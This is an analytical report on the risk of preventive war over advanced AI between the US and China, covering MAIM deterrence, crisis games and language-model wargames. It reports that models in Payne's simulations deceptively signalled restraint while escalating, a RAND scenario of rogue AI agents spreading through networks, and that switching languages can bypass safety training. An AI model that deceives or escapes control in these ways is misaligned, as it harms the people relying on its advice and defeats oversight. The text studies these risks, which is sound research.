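A small enough shift in power does not lead to an attack. If the rising state's chance of winning goes up only to 55%, waiting can be worth as much as 415 to the declining state, so it accepts a bargain. It attacks if that chance will rise above about 57%. If it isn't sure the jump to 80% will happen, it waits as long as it puts the probability of the jump below about 22%. A very costly war also deters it. When a war costs more than 200, fighting later would be worth nothing, so the formula no longer applies, and the declining state attacks only if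 the cost is below 400. Above that, it does better to wait and lose everything in dispute. A government that expected its rival to destroy it, and not just take what was in dispute, would attack even at a higher cost.

Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel the same desperation. They might equally be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case China would want to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them.

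An attack on an AI programme could also require much less of the attacker than the war in the example. A state might damage a rival's project without sending troops, and perhaps without anyone being able to prove who did it, so the threat of retaliation would deter the state less. But Mueller notes that an attack small enough to hide may not achieve much.

### How much AI could shift the balance of power

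Fearon doubts that AI would cause a large shift in the balance of power between nuclear states. A state that can destroy some of its enemy's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the enemy's drones are. North Korea has a tiny economy, 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running risks, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent.

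To escape this situation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads and hit them at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If it depended on 1,000 separate steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, the chance of them all succeeding would be about 37%. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or cutting its command systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered by underwater drone or smuggled in cargo.

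Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, worry more about how quickly a state with superintelligence could invent and field new weapons than about any particular weapon. A defender might not have time to build Fearon's countermeasures. Some of them would also be alarming. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could hide nuclear devices inside its rival's territory, or program missiles to operate without further contact after launch. These measures would preserve the state's deterrent but increase the risk of an accident or a false alarm.

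Fearon's case is strongest where a state's survival is at stake. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, so a government might still fear losing a disputed territory. A government that expected AI to disarm it would have the same motive to attack even if it was wrong. Mueller therefore advises the American government not to oversell the military potential of AGI while the United States is ahead. He admits that the government has little influence on these expectations compared with companies trying to attract investors.

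### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the prospect of attack to deter states from trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it can dominate all the others, while one that loses control of it may endanger everyone. They therefore expect states to be ready to disable a rival's project, and a state that knows this to hesitate before starting one.

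The three call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the usual term for the two sides' vulnerability to each other in the Cold War. But a nuclear power retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts because its rival is making progress. MAIM therefore depends on how well states can judge their rivals' progress.

The threatened response escalates in stages. A state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them. The last stage is wider hostilities that put targets unrelated to AI at risk. Each stage gives the rival a chance to back down. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human help.

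In the worked example, MAIM would keep the peace by preventing the jump from 50% to 80%. This works only if AI projects remain visible to rivals and vulnerable to attack. The proposal therefore includes talks to clarify what would provoke a response, inspections of data centres, and a warning against hardening AI facilities in ways a rival could see as escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold off a bid for dominance for some years, until states could move to a more stable arrangement they could verify.

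### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting frontier development. It must be impossible to take the forbidden step without crossing the red line, and others must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The damage must outweigh what the other side hopes to gain, and that side must weigh gains against losses when deciding what to do.

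Abecassis thinks the red line is the weakest part. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work may grow gradually, so no single advance would clearly justify an attack. A model built to write software would also be better at AI research, whether or not its makers intended that. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model can do, and a foreign government would judge it through spies. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but Abecassis calls this circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise finds reliable observation harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

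Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works with vague limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test where that threshold lies. But the comparison helps their argument less than it seems to, because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a recursion could begin inside a data centre without any change visible from outside.

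They also answer the worry that a recursion might be over in days or weeks. They say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. That may be enough time for one attack, but it is less clear that a government could detect the recursion, convince itself that the evidence is sound, and then try several levels of sabotage in turn, giving the rival a chance to stop after each.

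A second dispute is about how much damage sabotage could do. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it, because developers can return to a saved copy of a model and spread their computing across many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached.

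Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development needs data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The two sides seem to have different goals in mind. Delaying one enormous training project is far easier than crippling a country's whole AI industry. A delay might be enough if only one company were close to superintelligence, but it would achieve little against China if several of its dozens of developers were close.

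If sabotage only causes delay, it may not deter. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or carries on and suffers an attack. It might as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. To deter it, the threat would have to include something worse than losing the project, which means attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI. Abecassis warns that this would replace a fairly stable kind of deterrence, which works by making the project fail, with a more dangerous kind that works by punishment.

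Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. The state would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to stop would show everyone else what it intended. This is a reasonable case for sabotage as a way to gain time and information, but a weaker one for calling MAIM deterrence, since the state would not have been deterred.

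Rehman and colleagues' most serious objection is that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and might start a war over a misunderstanding, a situation they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race itself creates this danger, with or without MAIM, and that agreed triggers and gradual responses would reduce it. They are right that a frightened government might attack without any doctrine. But a doctrine would also lead armed forces to prepare such attacks, and a rival that discovered the preparations could not tell whether they were meant to deter or to strike first.

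Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Governments could monitor those more easily, and an attack would come long before anybody was near superintelligence. But states would also have to give up, or at least postpone, many of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Making an attack pointless

Mueller and Mazarr, two of MAIM's critics at RAND, have each since helped to develop an alternative. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry, including the ability to survive a first strike, or "ride it out". The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would not be worth launching, and prepare to counter any new weapons a rival's AI produced.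 The strategy would neither slow AI development nor aim to win the race. A later RAND paper adds that a country that loses the race to advanced AI might pull ahead afterwards if it were better at withstanding the damage AI can cause.

In his 2025 chapter, Mueller writes that such protection could involve active defences, concealment, stronger buildings and software, and spare capacity, some of it in allied countries. Most of these measures threaten nobody, so they are less likely than new missiles to set off a security dilemma. But a country has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. The private companies that own most American AI infrastructure may also resist giving up efficiency for resilience.

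MAIM requires data centres to be vulnerable to attack, so resilience works against it. A rival has little reason to attack a data centre that can survive, but it also has no way to stop what is going on inside. A frightened rival that sees the protection going up may decide to strike while it still can. Mueller accepts that a state cannot maximise both protection and the reassurance that comes from being vulnerable. Resilience therefore works best if it is in place well before anybody expects a decisive advantage.

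In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for AI-enabled terrorism, cyberattacks and loss of control. Mazarr does not expect the promise to achieve much alone, because the two countries trust each other too little, but he thinks it would be a base for further confidence-building measures.

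His proposal depends on his forecast that superintelligence will come in a thousand small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would give one country power over the rest. Fearon's condition supports this reasoning. If the rising state's chance of winning went from 50% to 80% by three points a year, no single year's change would be large enough to make the declining state attack. The rising state could keep the peace each year by conceding part of that year's benefit. If an intelligence explosion caused the same change within a few months, the declining state would again do better to fight, and a promise not to attack would not hold.

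### Promising not to exploit a lead

The declining state in the example attacks because it can't rely on its rival's promise. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss the idea that American assurances would comfort Russia, for example. Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately.

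They identify two obstacles. Penalties that look heavy today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and power may change the leaders who have it.

These obstacles rule out some familiar ways of showing good faith. A state can sometimes prove that it is serious by spending money, but here an aggressive state would spend just as much, because it plans to dominate everyone later and so has even more to gain from avoiding an attack. A public promise puts the country's reputation at risk, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would have less need of a good reputation.

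Collateral is more promising in principle. In the worked example, the rising state gains 200 by going to war rather than keeping to an equal split. If a third party held more than 200 worth of the rising state's assets, and the state would lose them by attacking, it would keep its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. But rapid economic growth might make the chips a small loss, and a country powerful enough to dominate its rivals might be able to take its chips back.

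The United States could instead try to make itself unable to launch an attack. It could build AI systems that refuse to help with one, or weapons that fire only in response to aggression. But developers do not yet know how to make an AI refuse reliably, and rivals would need to be sure that the United States had no secret systems without the restriction. Even an AI that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that people later turned into weapons.

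More modest steps are available now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, although it would have to draft the law carefully. A 2014 bill that never passed covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to an AI-enabled strike that involved no soldiers and ended within hours. Chinese leaders would find it harder to offer this kind of reassurance, since China has no independent legislature to hold them to their word.

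Patell and Guest concede that none of this would fully reassure a government that was certain it faced an aggressive America about to gain a decisive advantage. But few governments would be so certain, because they would have to believe that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, and that it would use it against them. If a government thinks each of these is 60% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 22%, right at the threshold for attacking in the worked example. If American restraint lowers only the last figure, from 60% to 40%, the overall chance falls to 14%, so a promise can help to prevent a war even if it is not fully believable.

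### When the danger would be greatest

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases. At first both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is about to achieve it, then only one has it, and finally both have it.

According to the theory of preventive war, neither country has much reason to attack while both are still pursuing AGI, because the shift in power is distant and uncertain and the victim would have time to rebuild. The reason becomes much stronger when one country is about to reach AGI, because the shift is then close and looks likely, and an attack might still prevent it. An intelligence recursion would probably begin at this stage too, so MAIM would call for its most serious responses when both governments had the most to fear.

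The danger after one country has AGI depends on how quickly it can turn AGI into power. CNAS stresses that this would not be automatic, because the country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a reasonable cost. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) similarly distinguishes early leads that become lasting dominance from those that bring only temporary gains. If the leader gains power slowly, the country without AGI still has time to attack, but it also has time to catch up and less to fear. If the leader gains power quickly, an attack may soon be hopeless. Once the rival comes close to AGI, the leader's own advantage is about to shrink, and Mueller notes that the leader might strike to keep its monopoly.

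Once both states have AGI, neither can gain by preventing the other from getting it. But the fear of falling behind could return if one of them approached superintelligence.

CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government might then attack because it mistakenly thought its rival was about to achieve AGI, or fail to notice that the rival really was. CNAS recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and open diplomatic channels with China about AI. It also recommends that American officials rehearse when and how they might intervene to block a Chinese AGI programme. There are sensible reasons to recommend such rehearsals, but a Chinese planner who read the recommendation would have one more reason to fear a preventive attack.

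Kreps would rather pass through the uncertain period quickly. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI itself might help by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. If two governments ran similar simulations, their expectations might converge even though their aims differed.

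Better forecasts would make war by misunderstanding less likely, but they would not remove the motive in Fearon's model, where both sides already know everything and the declining state attacks because it foresees its loss of power. Speed strengthens that motive because power shifts by a large amount in a short time. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so the alternative to speed was decades of uncertainty. Brundage, in the same collection, expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the uncertain period will be short even if no one hurries, and governments will have little time to build the resilience or trust that could help them get through it.

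## What crisis games and simulations have found

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers ask people to rehearse the decision. In a crisis game, players take the roles of leaders, receive reports of an emergency and argue about how to respond. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) recommends games for problems in which nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they affect one another. A game can reveal an option that planners have overlooked or a way a government might misread an event, but it can't show how likely a war is, because the designers invent the crisis and the players know the consequences aren't real.

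RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations called "Day After" AGI games. In a typical game, 10 to 16 people spend two hours as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and has two turns, and the situation is usually worse in the second. The players must recommend a course of action to the president. RAND's analysts then review the notes to identify the judgments that the discussion depended on.

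### A Chinese crash programme

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise about a race to AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

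The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. China's timetable made sense only if certain technical assumptions were true, and the company had an interest in being believed. The players wanted the government to be able to judge such claims itself, and to work out quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting or brief advantage.

Players often favoured helping American developers go faster, and suggested investing capital, relaxing energy regulations, and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Chinese officials who already feared falling behind could easily see these measures as the start of an American crash programme, even though none of them is an attack on China.

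Beyond that, the players disagreed. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up their own country's, while those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how much the first country to reach AGI would gain. The more they expected it to gain, the more seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

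These are the same beliefs that separate a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma, and people in the same imaginary cabinet held very different ones despite seeing the same intelligence. A real president might therefore hear advice suited to each dilemma at one meeting, and a change of personnel could change the policy even if China's behavior stayed the same.

Players who expected a large first-mover advantage also thought there was little time. They recommended aggressive measures that the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures. That seems especially risky in this scenario, because those procedures let other departments question a doubtful intelligence report.

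The exercise can't show whether China would have accepted an entente, since nobody played China. It also begins with a Chinese crash programme already under way, so it provides no evidence on whether China is likely to start one.

### A cyberattack that nobody can trace

The Robot Insurgency exercise gives the same committee a different scenario. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that the attack was launched by AI agents outside anyone's control, not by a government or terrorist group. The agents, whose motives are unknown, are spreading through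 networks around the world and taking over factories.

In all four runs, the players tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the answer changed almost everything they wanted to do. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and thought the United States would have to respond forcefully and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

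The players did not think the United States could do all of these things. It would find it very hard to mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for China's close cooperation against a rogue AI. A government that wrongly blamed China in the first week could therefore spend that week threatening a country whose help it would need a week later.

Waiting for better evidence would avoid this mistake, but the players also feared further attacks. They said that not knowing what might come next would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. A rogue AI could therefore bring two nuclear powers closer to war even if neither had done anything to the other.

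The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These precautions would give the government something useful to do while it investigated, which might relieve the pressure to retaliate too early.

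Many of the other things the players wanted did not exist. They knew of no good way to shut down particular kinds of robots and vehicles without shutting down all of them, and they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. Some machines might be foreign-made, so American officials would need help from companies abroad. The government would also depend on private network owners for information about what the AI was doing, and perhaps on AI companies for the expertise to analyse it. In the second turn, the agents did not communicate, and the players did not know how to find out the agents' goals.

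Several players recommended that the government invest in tracing AI-enabled attacks and in determining whether they were accidental or deliberate. That would help American officials avoid blaming the wrong country. But Chinese networks might be under attack too, and Chinese officials would wonder whether the United States was responsible. An American finding that a rogue AI was responsible would do little to calm the crisis unless Beijing also believed it.

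The importance of finding the culprit is probably not peculiar to one group of players, since every group had the same argument even though their makeup varied a great deal. Across the four runs, 17 of the 50 places went to current or former government officials and 33 to analysts, 15 of them junior. The third run had one official among its twelve players, and the fourth had eleven officials and no analysts.

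The players' willingness to cooperate with China is harder to interpret. The designers emphasised loss of control, and in the second turn they told the players that a rogue AI was responsible. Real officials would probably have to act on a disputed assessment. Recommending cooperation in a game is also easier than arranging it in an emergency with a government that may suspect a trick. Four runs are too few to estimate how often officials would choose to cooperate, and RAND plans to look for trends only after many more runs of each scenario.

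RAND has since used the format for other emergencies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which somebody accidentally releases an AI-designed virus and causes a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials, fifteen to twenty at a time, played cabinet ministers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. These exercises bring in more people and countries, but for the rivalry between the United States and China, the most useful addition would be Chinese officials working through the same untraceable attack.

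### Games in which the rival can answer

Other games give the rival a team of its own. Intelligence Rising, a game about the development of AI, usually has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers concluded from running it that the companies generally end up racing one another. They also found that the companies stress safety when they talk to governments but often give it a low priority internally.

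Games can reveal differences between what a company tells the government and what it decides in private, because the facilitators know both, as outsiders rarely do with a real company. But players who neglect safety lose nothing if they are wrong, so they may be more reckless than real executives.

In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying AI that would transform the world. The game's developers have become more worried about this over time. These players are acting as the theory of preventive war predicts a declining state will. Other people play the leader, so the rival they attack can hit back. The game therefore shows that an attack can look sensible to people in that position. It can't show how often real governments would come to the same conclusion, because players know that transformative AI will probably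 arrive before the game ends, whereas a real government might doubt that it was coming.

The facilitators also noticed that interruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress without stopping it, and make relations between the players less stable. Critics of MAIM expect sabotage to have much the same effects.

An experiment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, seems to point the other way. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 whose players had at least ten years of experience in national security. The researchers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its national security institutions, so that a consistent difference in behaviour would probably be due to that information and not to the players' personalities. They found no observable effect on strategy.

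The two results may be compatible. CSIS asked about AI as one more part of a rival's military and intelligence services, while in Intelligence Rising a government may see its rival about to deploy something that changes the balance of power. Perhaps a rival close to a breakthrough would frighten experienced officials even though military AI in general doesn't especially frighten them. That would fit Fearon's model of preventive war. The CSIS games can't settle this, because they predate most of the progress that now makes a breakthrough seem close, and a series of games can easily miss a small effect.

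### Language models as national leaders

Some researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These experiments test whether a government would be wise to rely on AI in a crisis, a practical question because defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI for analysis and planning. They are little help in predicting whether states will race to build AI, since a model's choices are not evidence of what a president or a general secretary would do.

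Models are much easier to study than officials. According to an article in War on the Rocks, researchers can run hundreds of games with models in hours and change one instruction at a time, while a few dozen human games would take months. Researchers can therefore measure a particular model's behavior precisely, but even a thousand runs provide evidence only about that model, and a new version may behave differently.

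*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two early studies, both from 2024, with worrying results. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same scenario, a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and failed to properly account for differences between opponents. Their choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

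In another exercise, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), a human committee and one played by GPT-4 each managed the same crisis, while people playing China responded to each separately. Using the same scenario makes the comparison fairer, but with only one committee of each kind, it is impossible to tell how much of any difference is due to chance.

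In Payne's own experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to the regime's survival.

Each turn, the model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action did not have to match, so the model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They had descriptions but no numbers, so the model had to work out for itself which were more extreme. Both sides chose at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with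 a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

No model ever gave way or withdrew, even when it was losing badly. At most, a model reduced the level of violence. All three used nuclear weapons readily, although a full strategic attack was rare. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to comply. The models also used deception, signalling intentions they did not follow.

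Deadlines changed their behaviour sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against the other two models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. In games between the two, Claude won all three without a deadline and GPT-5.2 won all three with one. GPT-5.2 had seemed passive in the open-ended games, but it was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline.

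This may be the most important result for a government considering such a model as an adviser. A model could seem cautious in ordinary tests and then recommend something extreme when time was running out. Officials would be most likely to consult it when time was short, for instance if they believed that a rival would reach superintelligence within weeks.

A second result from Payne's games is that conflict sped up when both sides were highly credible. Payne cites work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation might make a nuclear threat more credible because it leaves people less room to back down, so a government might be tempted to automate its threats. If human leaders reacted as the players did in these games, two governments that each automated their threats could both end up less safe.

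The choice of model could matter too. In an earlier study, Payne and Alloui-Cros had models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and recorded nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating when others took advantage of them. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. Payne saw similar differences between newer models in the nuclear games. Two governments with the same information might get different advice because they had bought their systems from different companies.

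There are good reasons not to read Payne's results as a forecast, even of how AI would behave. There were only 21 games, and each had to end with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to keep fighting. The simulated accidents could only make matters worse. The models may also have treated the crisis as fictional. Developers have since released more capable models, which could behave better or worse in a crisis.

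*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the games were also in English. Earlier research had found that models make different value judgments in Arabic and in English, and that people can get around some safety training by using other languages. The paper examines whether a language's cultural associations could instead make a model more restrained about nuclear weapons. If so, American and Chinese officials could get different advice from the same model when asking the same question in their own languages.

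*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. This is useful because a government might also ask an AI whether to accept a treaty, long before any crisis. A model that never gives way in a simulated war might be just as unwilling to recommend a compromise in treaty negotiations, but only separate tests can show whether it is.

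## How the competition has affected safety so far

The United States and China have been competing over frontier AI for several years, so the models and games can be compared with what governments and companies have done. This record provides evidence about whether states are racing to reach superintelligence first or only competing for customers, prestige and military uses, and about whether either kind of competition has made developers less careful.

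### How far behind China is

Epoch AI ranks models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

This kind of lag is the time since an American model first scored as well. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, released seven and a half months earlier. But V3.2's true score could be anywhere from about 141 to 147. At the bottom of that range it would match o3-mini, ten months older, and at the top it would match Grok 4, less than five months older, so analysts using the same results could disagree about the lag by several months.

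The gap seems to have shrunk in 2026. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, so this is a rough guide to the national gap, although the national gap would be smaller if a Chinese developer had kept a better model closed.

In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the top Anthropic and OpenAI models at one kind of web programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 had more mixed results in Moonshot's own 35 tests, beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in only 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

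According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up with the US. Other close observers disagreed. The newsletter Interconnects put the gap at three to five months, and thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. A fair estimate is that the best Chinese models were four to six months behind in the middle of 2026.

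Some published figures make the gap look much smaller because they measure scores instead of time. Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3% for October. A developer might need a month or a year to gain the last 3%, so these figures are compatible with a lag of several months.

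The gap also varies by skill. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested K3 on hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models took full control in about 20 cases and K3 in none. For a government worried about its networks, these results matter more than K3's skill at web programming.

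### Controls on chips and AI technology

Rendall and colleagues note that the United States repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In November 2026, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, tightened them by announcing a rule on remote access to "super intelligence" chips (the administration's name for all AI is "super intelligence"). Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad.

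Under the new rule, a data centre needs a licence to use these chips to provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert them. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt from this second requirement.

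The rule took effect on 19 November. Within a week, people speaking anonymously to the press said that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release a model in November with about three trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but the rule could delay it into 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) also attributes Z.ai's delay to American companies getting better at preventing *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one.

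Stafford and colleagues' model of a race suggests that a laggard might respond to such controls by gambling on a system it barely understands. There is no sign of that here so far. Z.ai instead released a smaller model with a design that it says makes up for its size. But a few weeks is too short to judge, and a company can cut its testing without telling anyone.

In October 2026 China also proposed export controls, which would restrict 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers running a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website or app. It exempts technology already public. According to ChinaTalk, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

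Both governments present their controls as protective. The US Bureau of Industry and Security says it is stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions, and China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and will leave most AI technology freely exportable. Each government could be sincere and still see the other's controls as an attempt to hold it back, as happens in a security dilemma.

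The reports about distillation also bear on whether the United States could slow down without losing its lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can achieve with its own chips, data and talent from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggling, espionage and the use of American models. They argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If much of China's progress depends on copying better American models, an American slowdown would slow China too.

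In that case, Katzke and Futerman's hypothetical American government would be wrong to put China's chance of building superintelligence first as high as 20%. Nobody has measured how heavily China depends on American models. The delay at Z.ai suggests that distillation matters to at least one leading company, but the evidence comes from anonymous sources, one of whom said safeguards against distillation were only part of the cause.

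### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has studied the idea of an AI race, writes that the story of China racing to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that neither the United States nor China shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China's public statements and behaviour do not suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

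How Chinese companies release their models supports this view. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, eleven days after announcing it. A state that expected its best AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to let a company release that AI to everyone, including the US military.

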